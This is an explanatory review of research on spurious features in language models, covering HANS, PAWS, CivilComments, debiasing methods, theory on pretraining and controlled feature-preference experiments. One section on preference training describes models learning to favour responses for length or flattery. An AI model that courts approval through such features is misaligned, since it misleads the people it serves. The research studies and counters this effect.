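# Does multi-task training or large-scale pretraining reduce reliance on unknown spurious features in language models?

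## What spurious features are and why it matters that they are unknown

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but doesn't entail it, because the judge paid the actor. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, gave pairs like this to four language-processing models that did well on the standard test for the task. The models nearly always answered "entailment", because they had learned a rule that fits the training data but has little to do with what the sentences mean.

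A spurious feature is a property of the input, such as word overlap, that correlates with the label in the training data but is not enough to determine it in general. A core feature determines the label wherever the task comes up; here it is roughly who did what to whom. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, and minority examples are the training examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often use "spurious correlations" more loosely, with no formal definition, to mean only that a feature is useful in training and unreliable elsewhere. A survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, lists other shortcuts based on negation words, the position of the answer in a passage and writing style.

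A hypothetical example shows why ordinary training leaves shortcuts in place. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pairs with high word overlap, and 9,800 of them are entailments. The other 200 are the minority examples. A model that answers "entailment" to all of them is right 98% of the time, and its accuracy on new high-overlap pairs from the same source, called in-distribution accuracy, will be about the same. On a test set of high-overlap pairs in which only half are entailments, the same rule scores 50%. A test set built so that a particular shortcut fails is called a challenge set, and accuracy on it is called robust accuracy. A model that had learned the core feature perfectly would beat the shortcut by two points on the ordinary test and by fifty on the challenge set. Ordinary training rewards only the two-point gain, which a large network can also achieve on the training set by memorising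 the 200 minority examples.

Real training data contain few counterexamples to the overlap rule. In MNLI, the main training set for the task, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of the pairs where it applies. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever that happens, gets those right. Neither shortcut gets the remaining 128 pairs right, in a training set of 393,000. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 pairs that contradict the rule instead of 261, probably because they matched words differently. Either count is less than 0.2% of the data.

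### The datasets

The shortcuts in MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) come from how the dataset was collected. Crowdworkers were given a premise and asked to write three hypotheses: one that the premise entails, one that contradicts it and one that is neutral. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to add "not" to the premise, and a quick way to write an entailment is to delete some of the premise's words.

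McCoy and colleagues built the HANS challenge set to test whether models rely on MNLI's overlap rule. It covers three versions of the rule. Under the loosest, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. Under a narrower version, it entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the narrowest, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each version, HANS has ten sentence templates, five where the rule is right and five where it is wrong, with 1,000 examples generated from each template. Half of the 30,000 examples are entailments, so a model that uses overlap alone scores exactly 50%.

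QQP (Quora Question Pairs) has a different task, which is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases of each other. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built its challenge set, PAWS, after noticing that only about 1,000 QQP pairs consist of identical words and that 80% of those are paraphrases. QQP therefore has few pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New ...", which share all their words but differ in meaning. To produce more, they used a program to rearrange the words of each question, kept the versions that a language model scored as fluent, and had people correct the sentences. Five annotators then judged each pair, and they kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. The part of PAWS drawn from QQP has 12,665 pairs, of which 677 are test data.

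Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so the overlap rule scores about 31% on them, while a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%. A score of 50% on PAWS is therefore well above the overlap rule but well below that constant answer, whereas on HANS the overlap rule itself scores 50%.

CivilComments has no separate challenge set. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the data, which consists of online comments with crowdsourced labels for the identities each comment mentions. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets whose training and test conditions differ, includes a version with 450,000 comments. The task is to classify comments as toxic or not, and the spurious feature is the mention of an identity. A classifier may learn to flag harmless comments because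 they contain the word "Muslim" or "Black".

The measure here is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy over groups of examples that share the same combination (s, y) of spurious feature s and label y. In the invented example, the shortcut averages 98% accuracy but has a worst-group accuracy of zero, since it gets every high-overlap non-entailment wrong. CivilComments has eight identities and two labels, which makes 16 groups, and they overlap because a comment can mention several identities. With ordinary training, the model in *WILDS* reached 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

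The whole gap can't be blamed on identity words. Toxic comments are rare in the data, and the model did worse on them in general. Weighting toxic and non-toxic comments equally, regardless of identity, raised accuracy on the worst group to 69.2%. Annotators may also disagree more about some groups than others, which would lower any model's accuracy on those groups.

### Remedies that need the feature named

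The simplest remedy for a spurious feature is to add counterexamples to the training data, but this requires knowing what the feature is. Zhang and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85% by adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data.

A subtler method leaves the data alone and changes what the model can gain from the shortcut. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first train a deliberately limited classifier that sees only the suspect feature. They freeze it and train the main model beside it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label:

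p(y | x) ∝ p_limited(y | x) · p_main(y | x)

Training adjusts the main model until the product fits the labels. At test time they throw the limited classifier away.

Under the usual loss function (cross-entropy), each example pushes up the score of its correct label by one minus that label's current probability. The invented example can be treated as a choice between entailment and non-entailment, with a main model that starts by giving each a probability of one half. In ordinary training, every pair pushes with a force of 0.5, so the entailments contribute 4,900 and the minority examples 100, and the model moves towards "entailment". The limited classifier, once added, gives every high-overlap pair a 98% probability of entailment. Each entailment then pushes with 0.02 and each minority example with 0.98, so each group contributes 196. These contributions cancel out, so only features other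 than overlap can reduce the error.

He and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI in this way and tested it on HANS. They scored the non-entailment pairs by F1, which combines the share of the model's "non-entailment" answers that are correct with the share of non-entailment pairs it finds. A later talk, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), reports a score of 36.4 with ordinary training, 48.1 when the limited classifier sees only the hypothesis, 48.3 when it sees the words of both sentences without their order, and 57.7 when it gets hand-made measures of overlap. Accuracy on MNLI is 84.5% with ordinary training and 84.3%, 82.1% and 81.7% with the three limited classifiers, in the same order. He concludes that better knowledge of the feature brings a larger improvement.

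That is a fair reading of the last step, but the baseline is uncertain. In the 2019 paper, the untreated model scores 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9 on the three parts of HANS, an average of 6.7 rather than the talk's 36.4, although the treated scores match. Also, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect overlap, yet it accounts for more than half of the total gain on either baseline. So a rough suspicion about where the problem lies helps somewhat, but the experiment doesn't establish why.

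Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes the objective instead. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of the average loss of model θ on g

The method needs group labels, which mark whether each training example has the feature. On MNLI, the feature was the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). Combining its presence or absence with the three class labels gives six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. With the method, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

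The gain appeared only with early stopping. A large network trained to the end fits nearly every training example, including those from minority groups, so every group's training loss is close to zero and group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce. Under those conditions, group DRO reached 66.4%, against 65.7% for ordinary training. Specifying the spurious feature doesn't always add much either. On CivilComments in *WILDS*, group DRO with groups based on toxicity and mentions of Black identity reached 70.0%, hardly distinguishable from the 69.2% for reweighting by toxicity alone.

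The larger difficulty is that someone has to know the feature first. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* that group labels are expensive, and Du and colleagues note that cleaning up a dataset deals only with the biases people have recognised. He and colleagues make the stronger claim that good performance on the shifted data is impossible if nobody knows the feature and there is no additional information. When the shortcut and the right rule both fit the training set, there is no way to tell them apart from that set alone.

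### Pretraining and multi-task training as sources of other information

"Additional information" need not be a description of the feature. It could be other text.

Pretraining is training on large amounts of general text, usually by predicting hidden or next words, before training for any particular task. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on data for the task. BERT, used in several of the experiments above, has a base version with 110 million parameters (adjustable numerical weights) and was pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text. RoBERTa has the same design but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. To fine-tune either model on MNLI, researchers add a small output layer for the three labels and continue training on the labelled pairs.

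Multi-task training means training one model on several tasks or datasets at once, with most of its parameters shared. Tu and colleagues, for instance, give each dataset its own output layer on top of a shared BERT. The target task is the one whose accuracy they measure, and the auxiliary data are all the other data they train on.

Pretraining and multi-task training might help a model learn from the 200 minority examples, without anyone having to identify word overlap as a spurious feature. A model that starts from random parameters would have to learn from those 200 pairs both that word order matters and how English grammar marks who paid whom. A pretrained model may already represent the grammar, since predicting words well requires some of it, so it may only need the pairs to learn how that grammar relates to the label. Auxiliary data might also help, because paraphrase pairs that differ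 in word order could teach the same distinction that the hard inference pairs require. Earlier theory, which Tu and colleagues cite, holds that learning related tasks together reduces the number of examples each one needs.

Pretraining does not guarantee that a model will use sentence structure instead of spurious features. A pretrained model also represents word overlap, probably more easily than it represents structure. McCoy and colleagues mention that BERT does well on tests of grammatical agreement, which require telling a sentence's subject from its object. Yet their fine-tuned BERT failed on every HANS pair in which the subject and object are swapped. The model had the relevant information, but fine-tuning on MNLI did not lead it to use that information.

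### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

What it means to reduce reliance on a feature depends on the feature. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the word "Titanic" in a film review with the word "not". Both words may correlate with a label in the training data, "Titanic" because famous films tend to get good reviews. Replacing "Titanic" with another title doesn't change the review's verdict, whereas deleting "not" from "not good" reverses it.

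Joshi and colleagues make this precise with two probabilities from the study of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Both probabilities are low for a film title. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, because its effect depends on what it negates. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so both features count as spurious. They concede that on a strict reading almost every feature in language would count as spurious, since context can alter the effect of nearly any feature.

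A good model should use word overlap, like the word "not", but shouldn't rely on it alone. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "paid" with "liked" in the second sentence reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. For features of this kind, the core feature is a combination, such as the matching words together with their grammatical roles.

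Joshi and colleagues tested the practical consequences of this with RoBERTa-large. They trained it on high-overlap MNLI pairs, with labels balanced so that overlap did not predict the label, and tested it on low-overlap pairs. Accuracy dropped badly, most of all on entailments. When they did the same with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" added to the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly changed. They also erased each feature from the model's internal representation. Erasing the punctuation did little harm, but erasing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the minority examples, presumably because it also removed the useful combinations.

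Reliance on overlap is also harder to measure than reliance on a film title, which one can test by changing the title. To test whether a model relies only on overlap, one has to hold overlap fixed and vary the rest of the sentence, which may introduce constructions the model has rarely seen. HANS uses passives and phrases like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which are rare in MNLI. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of the non-entailments in HANS right but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's own held-out data. A low HANS score therefore reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliarity with the constructions, and it's hard to say how much each contributes.

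### What "unknown" means in these experiments

In work on this question, "unknown" usually means that the training procedure uses no information about the spurious feature, even though the researchers know of it. For example, a team fine-tunes a model without using information about word overlap, then tests it on HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built because they suspected that models rely on overlap. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that challenge examples are usually ordinary examples adapted to counter known correlations. There is no obvious way to avoid this, because whoever builds a test for a shortcut must have that shortcut in mind.

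Relying on challenge sets creates a selection effect, because they cover only features that people could notice and then write templates or annotation guidelines for. If nobody has thought of a feature, a remedy could fail on it without anyone finding out. It may be reasonable to infer that results on overlap and negation carry over to such features, but no experiment on HANS can check this.

Researchers can also use knowledge of the feature when they choose a model. They train many versions and keep the one that does best on validation data, which is set aside for this purpose. If that data has group labels, they can pick the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. For ordinary fine-tuning on a reduced version of CivilComments, Kulkarni and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 51.6% with no group labels and 67.4% with group labels on the validation data only. That difference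 of nearly 16 points is larger than the 14 points that group DRO gained over ordinary training in *WILDS*, and it required no change to the training objective.

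## What theory says pretraining can and cannot do

Gradient descent trains a network in many small steps, each adjusting the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. The network quickly comes to rely on a simple feature that predicts the label in almost every example. Once this has reduced the error, the few examples that the feature mispredicts do little to move the weights towards a more complicated one. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is a reason to expect a network that starts from random weights to learn word overlap before grammar. Pretraining would have to counteract that bias.

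Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, measured the bias in a problem small enough to check exactly. Each input has a context, which is one of 500 equally likely numbers, and a spurious feature, which has two possible values. The label depends only on whether the context is odd or even. The spurious feature always matches the label in 460 contexts and matches it half the time in the middle 40, so it disagrees with the label in 4% of examples.

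Chiang trained linear networks on this problem and counted the steps until they got every possible input right. Two-layer networks took 1,953 steps on average, but only 392 when the spurious feature was a coin toss in all 500 contexts and so useless. A feature that is right 96% of the time therefore made learning take about five times as many steps, even though the context revealed the answer in every example. For much of the delay, the networks stayed at 96% accuracy.

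Chiang then added a pretraining stage, in which the first layer learned to predict the spurious feature from the context. With this stage, the two-layer networks needed 857 steps instead of 1,953. With only 50 contexts the gain was small (614 steps instead of 691), presumably because each context then appears often enough for the networks to learn it quickly without pretraining. Without pretraining, the weights on the spurious feature initially grew faster than those on the context, and the networks reached 100% accuracy only once the weights on the middle contexts had overtaken those on the spurious feature. With pretraining, the weights on the spurious feature stopped growing after a few steps.

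The set-up favours pretraining somewhat, because Chiang chose which part of the input to predict and set some starting weights by hand so that the two features would compete on the same scale. Every network ended at 100% accuracy, so the counts measure a delay. A real model that stops training during that delay would still rely on the shortcut.

### The argument from masked words

BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the words in a text and trains the model to predict them. To do this well, the model has to estimate how likely each hidden word is, given the rest. Chiang argues that this estimate can take over the role of a spurious word. Call the spurious word X₁, the rest of the text X₂ and the label Y. The estimate is

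Π = P(X₁ | X₂)

The argument assumes that X₁ predicts the label well but not perfectly, that X₂ determines it completely, and that the pretrained model's estimate is exact.

The first claim is that Π is at least as informative about the label as the word is. Formally, I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This holds because Π contains everything that the context reveals about the word. Once a model has Π, seeing the actual word adds no information about the context, and therefore none about the label, which the context determines.

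In the problem with 500 contexts, Π determines the label in 460 of them and leaves both labels equally likely in the other 40. It therefore carries 0.92 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.76 for the spurious feature. Predictions based on either one would be right 96% of the time. But the spurious feature indicates the wrong label in 4% of examples, whereas Π is uninformative in 8% and never indicates the wrong label. A network that uses Π therefore has no wrong answer to unlearn on the minority examples.

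Chiang's printed proof also concludes that Π leaves no uncertainty about the label. That can't be right in general, because Π is the same for all 40 middle contexts, and half of them have one label and half the other. The inequality holds without that step. But the correction means that although Π makes the shortcut less misleading, a pretrained model still has to learn the right answers for the middle contexts from the labelled examples.

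An informative feature is no help if it is hard to learn, so the second claim is that learning from Π is as easy as learning from X₁. Chiang constructs a classifier to show this. It averages Π over the training examples with each label, which gives the frequency of the word under that label. Bayes' rule turns those frequencies into P(y | x₁), and the classifier predicts

p(y) = Σ P(y | x₁) · Π(x₁), summed over the possible values of x₁

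This is linear in Π. With n training examples, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the same rate as for counting how often the word and the label occur together, and its eventual loss is no higher. So an easy solution exists, but Chiang concedes that no theorem can settle whether gradient descent will learn it without making assumptions about the network.

Chiang offers two ways to relax the strong assumption that the context determines the label. The inequality still holds if the context influences both the word and the label, and the word does not itself influence the label. If the label instead produces the word and the context separately, the result is stronger: Π is as informative about the label as the entire context. Suppose a word appears in 90% of toxic comments and 10% of others, and that, given its context, a comment is toxic with probability p. Then Π = 0.1 + 0.8p, and a linear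 layer can recover p from Π.

This argument fits what Joshi and colleagues call irrelevant features, such as film titles, but it doesn't cover the word "not". If one masks "not" in "not good", the remaining words no longer determine the label, so the word does influence it. The argument doesn't cover word overlap either, because overlap is a relation between two sentences and there is no single word to mask. It therefore leaves out negation and word overlap, the two MNLI shortcuts that researchers have studied most.

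Chiang mentions two other limits. First, nobody knows during pretraining which word will be spurious, so the model learns to estimate every word, usually from text that includes the spurious one. Some of those other estimates may be more informative than Π and may also depend on the spurious word. Second, in practice people fine-tune the whole model on unmasked text, so Π never appears explicitly, though Chiang conjectures that the model's internal representation contains it.

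Chiang tested the idea on two real-text tasks. One is hate-speech detection, where the spurious words are mentions of groups, such as "gay" or "black". Chiang selected the training data so that every hateful comment contained such a mention. The other is finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The spurious feature there is the name itself, because a model can memorise names instead of using the context, and the test set swaps in names from another dataset. Chiang varied which words to mask during pretraining.

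| Pretraining | Harmless comments with a group mention flagged as hateful | F1 on swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Ordinary random masking | 25.1% | 56.5 |
| Some random words never masked | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| Spurious words never masked | 32.5% | 53.2 |
| Spurious words replaced by a blank symbol | 21.7% | 56.7 |

The third and fourth rows have the same expected number of masked words, so comparing them isolates the effect of having to predict the spurious words. Predicting them helps by about 7 points on hate speech and 3 on names. Pretraining that never masked a spurious word still achieved about two thirds of the reduction in false alarms and four fifths of the gain on names, which Chiang's theory doesn't explain. Accuracy on comments with group mentions rose only from 74.8% to 75.8% with ordinary masking, even though false alarms fell, which suggests that the pretrained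 models missed more of the hateful ones.

These experiments don't involve large-scale pretraining either. Chiang kept BERT's word embeddings, reset all the other layers, and pretrained on the text of each task's own training set.

### The argument from starting weights

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) reach a much less hopeful conclusion in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They treat pretraining as a choice of starting weights and ask when that choice still affects the trained model.

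Their theoretical model is logistic regression, which gives each input feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They assume that the training inputs leave some directions unused. For example, if all the training photographs were taken by day, no input has anything along the direction that represents night. They also assume that the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent then ends at

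ŵ = w* + (the part of w_start perpendicular to all the training inputs)

where w* depends only on the training data. The proof has two parts. Each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so no step can change the weights along an unused direction, and whatever pretraining put there stays. Along the directions that the inputs do use, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches it from any start.

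Pretraining can improve predictions on night-time photographs because fine-tuning on daytime photographs doesn't change the weights that matter only for night-time ones. If 90% of the cats in the training data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, both settings still occur with both animals, so fine-tuning sets the weight on the setting regardless of its pretrained value. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a change in the data "in-support" if every new input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and "out-of-support" otherwise. They propose as a rule of thumb that pretraining helps only with out-of-support changes. Reliance on a spurious feature normally shows up under an in-support change, when familiar combinations become more or less common.

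All their experiments use images and measure effective robustness. Models trained from scratch tend to fall on a line when their accuracy on the changed data is plotted against their ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is how far a pretrained model lies above that line, so it excludes the gain that any more accurate model would show.

One experiment tested pretrained models on four modified versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two of the changes were in-support. In one, a colour tint matched the class in half the training images but was random in the test images. In the other, the common and rare classes were swapped between training and testing. The other two changes were out-of-support, using tints that never appeared in training and images turned upside down. Pretrained models had close to zero effective robustness to the in-support changes and substantial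 effective robustness to the out-of-support ones. This held for two pretrained models and several ways of fine-tuning them.

For natural changes, they compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained model scored more than 1.8 points above the line, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images. Some scored far above the line on sketches of the same objects. They then trained a classifier to pick out the sketches and artworks that could pass for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the benefit mostly vanished on those. That fits the theory, but the estimate for sketches rests on only 162 of about 51,000 images.

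The test closest to CivilComments uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the full dataset had worst-group accuracy barely above the line for models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women, made a copy of each with the hair colour changed, and fine-tuned the same pretrained model on those 64 images. That model was accurate and robust, and it generalised to men better than models trained from scratch on such data.

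The 64 images are especially relevant to unknown features because editing only the hair breaks its link with everything else in the picture. The researchers therefore needed to know the core feature but not the spurious ones. Pretraining let the model learn the task from so few examples, and the edited data removed the bias.

### Reliance that survives complete training

Simplicity bias concerns the order in which a network learns features, but two results from 2026 give reasons to doubt that longer training would remove the problem.

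Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network it hardly changes during training, and the error then splits into independent components (along the kernel's eigenvectors), each of which shrinks at its own rate:

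remaining share of component i after time t = e^(−ηλᵢt)

Here η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue. If one component has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, 63% of the second remains when 1% of the first is left. Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks on clustered data and show that directions pointing to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues when the clusters are at similar distances from the origin. In a biased dataset, the large clusters are the examples that fit the shortcut, so networks learn the shortcut first.

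Their second result concerns the fully trained network. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

|w_k| = π_k m_k / (s² + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k its distance from the origin and s² the average spread within clusters. Take a cluster with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%, both at distance 1. With a spread of 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. With a spread of 0.001 they are nearly equal. So the imbalance remains at the optimum whenever examples within a cluster differ appreciably, as they do in real data. Penalising large outputs, a known remedy for shortcuts, doesn't change the ratio when training minimises squared error.

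Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained image model, ResNet-18, on CelebA and on Waterbirds, where the background correlates with the type of bird. From the model's predictions, they worked out by hand which labelling it had learned, then measured how closely that labelling and the true one aligned with the kernel's top eigenvectors. The shortcut labelling aligned more closely in both datasets, so pretraining had evidently not made the core feature the easier one to learn. But they didn't compare the model with an untrained ResNet-18, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining narrowed the difference.

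The other result concerns post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to favour the one that people preferred. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that DPO can leave a model relying on spurious features, such as length or flattery, however many pairs are used in training.

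They describe each response by core and spurious features and assume that the model scores responses by a weighted sum of them. They also assume that training changes the scores only slightly, which lets them replace the loss with a simpler approximation. Let μ be the average difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response, and Σ the matrix of average products of those differences. The change in the weights, θ, then settles where Σθ = (2/β)μ, with β controlling how closely the model stays to its starting point. For one core feature c and one spurious feature s, this gives

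θ_s = (2/β) · (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²)

The spurious feature gains weight if preferred responses have more of it on average (μ_s) or if it correlates with the core feature (Σ_cs), unless the two effects cancel. The formula does not depend on the number of pairs, so Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The second comes from the spurious weight and does not change with more pairs from the same source.

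The theorem's exception is more important than it looks. Suppose people's choices depend only on the core feature, through the same logistic rule that DPO fits. Then, to the same order of approximation, μ_s / μ_c equals Σ_cs / Σ_cc, the two terms cancel, and θ_s is zero. Correlation between the features is therefore not enough to sustain reliance on the spurious one. That reliance persists even with unlimited data if the spurious feature carries information about people's choices that a weighted sum of the core features does not capture.

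That condition is probably common in practice, and experiments show the effect. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper by its authors, describes a small neural network whose accuracy on data with the spurious correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The post also describes training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, to choose between hotels. The right choice depended on the core features (price, distance, rating and amenities), but street number, lobby size and similar details had a correlation of 0.99 with it. Accuracy was 92% on data like the training set, 74% when the correlation was removed and 64% when it was reversed. A model that used only the irrelevant details would have got nearly all the reversed cases wrong, so Llama relied considerably on the core features,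 but the drop in accuracy shows that pretraining did not stop it from using the irrelevant details too.

Moya and colleagues propose adding "ties", pairs of equally good responses with the winner chosen at random. Any feature that differs within these pairs then stops predicting the winner, even if nobody has thought of it. With ties making up 30% of the mix, Llama's accuracy on the reversed data rose to 87% when the tied responses differed greatly in irrelevant details. The researchers could select such ties because they had generated the hotels. Ties with little contrast raised accuracy to 77%. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues reached 92% with 500 well-chosen ties, compared with 75% for 500 random ones, but they again made the ties by altering known spurious features. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on ordinary preference data where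 the spurious features are unknown.

### Whether the results conflict

The hopeful and pessimistic results mostly describe different effects of pretraining. In Chiang's argument, pretraining supplies a new feature, Π, while in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, the features are fixed and pretraining only sets the initial weights on them. Pretraining a language model does both. If it supplies a representation of who paid whom, the best predictor on the same MNLI data may rely much less on word overlap. The condition in the DPO result works the same way, since better core features leave less for the spurious ones to explain. The pessimistic theory leaves out this possible benefit of new features, but the image models were deep networks with rich pretrained features, and pretraining still didn't make them more robust to the tints.

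The pretraining data may be part of the explanation. Π is a good substitute for a spurious word only if the model estimates it from text in which the word appears in the same contexts as in the biased training set. Chiang ensured this by pretraining on the task's own text, and suggests that this match may be why further pretraining on such text often helps. The image models had learned from pictures in which tint was unrelated to the class. General web text presumably lies in between. It may well associate group names with abuse, but there is no reason to expect it to reproduce a quirk of how crowdworkers wrote hypotheses.

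The results also differ in how much of training they describe. The logistic-regression theorem describes the end point and applies only if the loss has a minimum. When a model can fit every training example, as Chiang's networks could and large fine-tuned networks nearly can, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the weights grow.

Even where a minimum exists, training can take a long time to reach it if minority examples are rare. In a linear model with a core feature a and a spurious feature b, each either +1 or −1, training examples in which the two agree change both weights by the same amount, so the difference w_a − w_b stays the same. Only minority examples, where the features disagree, can change this difference, which determines the model's answer on those examples. Fine-tuning soon overwrites the pretrained difference if minority examples make up half the data, but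 much of it may survive the usual few passes over the data if they make up one in a thousand.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the share of images with a class-specific tint from 50% to 90%. Pretrained models gained some effective robustness, and they suggest that the models were extrapolating from the few images with random tints. They give the same explanation for Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained language models generalise better from minority examples, and they expect the benefit to be limited. In the linear model, if the training set has no minority examples, fine-tuning never changes w_a − w_b, so the pretrained weights alone determine which feature the model follows when the two disagree.

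## Controlled tests of which feature a pretrained model prefers

A model may fail on HANS because it prefers to use word overlap, or because it learned too little from the few minority examples in MNLI. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing the minority examples. They train a model on data in which two features predict the label equally well, then test it on examples where the features disagree. The model's answers show its feature preference, meaning which feature it uses when the training data favour neither.

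In the linear model, the pretrained weights alone determine which feature the model prefers. In a real network, fine-tuning also changes the features, so only an experiment can show which one the network prefers.

### How much pretraining it takes

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how a model's preference between linguistic and surface features changes with the amount of pretraining text. They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 tasks. The linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", and the control construction (present in "Sue is eager to sleep", absent from "Sue is likely to sleep"). The surface features are the word "the" anywhere in the sentence, "the" as the first word, "the" before "a", title case, and length.

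In one task, a model can predict the label from whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or from whether the sentence contains "the". In training, "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" has label 1, because its main verb is "hating" and it contains "the". "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" has label 0, because its main verb is "hated" and it doesn't contain "the". Both rules give the correct label for every training sentence. The test includes "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children", which is labeled 1 under the verb rule and 0 under the "the" rule.

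The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's test answers and the labels that the linguistic feature implies. If a model follows the linguistic feature on the same share of sentences for both labels, the score is twice that share minus one. In that case, a model that follows the verb on 90% of test sentences scores 0.8, and one that follows "the" on 90% scores −0.8.

A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be mixing the two rules or may have learned neither in a way that generalizes to the test sentences, which come from different templates. Warstadt and colleagues therefore added nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which that feature alone predicts the label. They left out the scores of any model that did badly on the relevant control.

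They pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth model was the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model 267 times, for a total of 3,471 runs, using three learning rates on every control task and on four versions of every ambiguous task.

Most models did almost perfectly on most of the controls, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with adjectives and the control construction. When a surface feature was also available, every model pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer mostly used it. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the linguistic feature with any regularity, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. The models therefore needed much less pretraining data to detect the linguistic features than to prefer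 them.

Each task has four versions, in which minority examples make up 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data. In a training set of 10,000 sentences, that is 0, 10, 30 or 100 sentences. Models with more pretraining needed fewer minority examples to change which feature they preferred.

| Pretraining text | Minority examples needed before the linguistic feature takes over |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Not fully achieved at 1% |
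| 10 or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Partly achieved with none |

These overall patterns varied a lot by surface feature. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to length even without minority examples. Title case influenced the models most, followed by the presence and position of "the". This may be because title case changes nearly every word the model reads, whereas no single word indicates the length. When title case competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 minority examples and the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually needed none.

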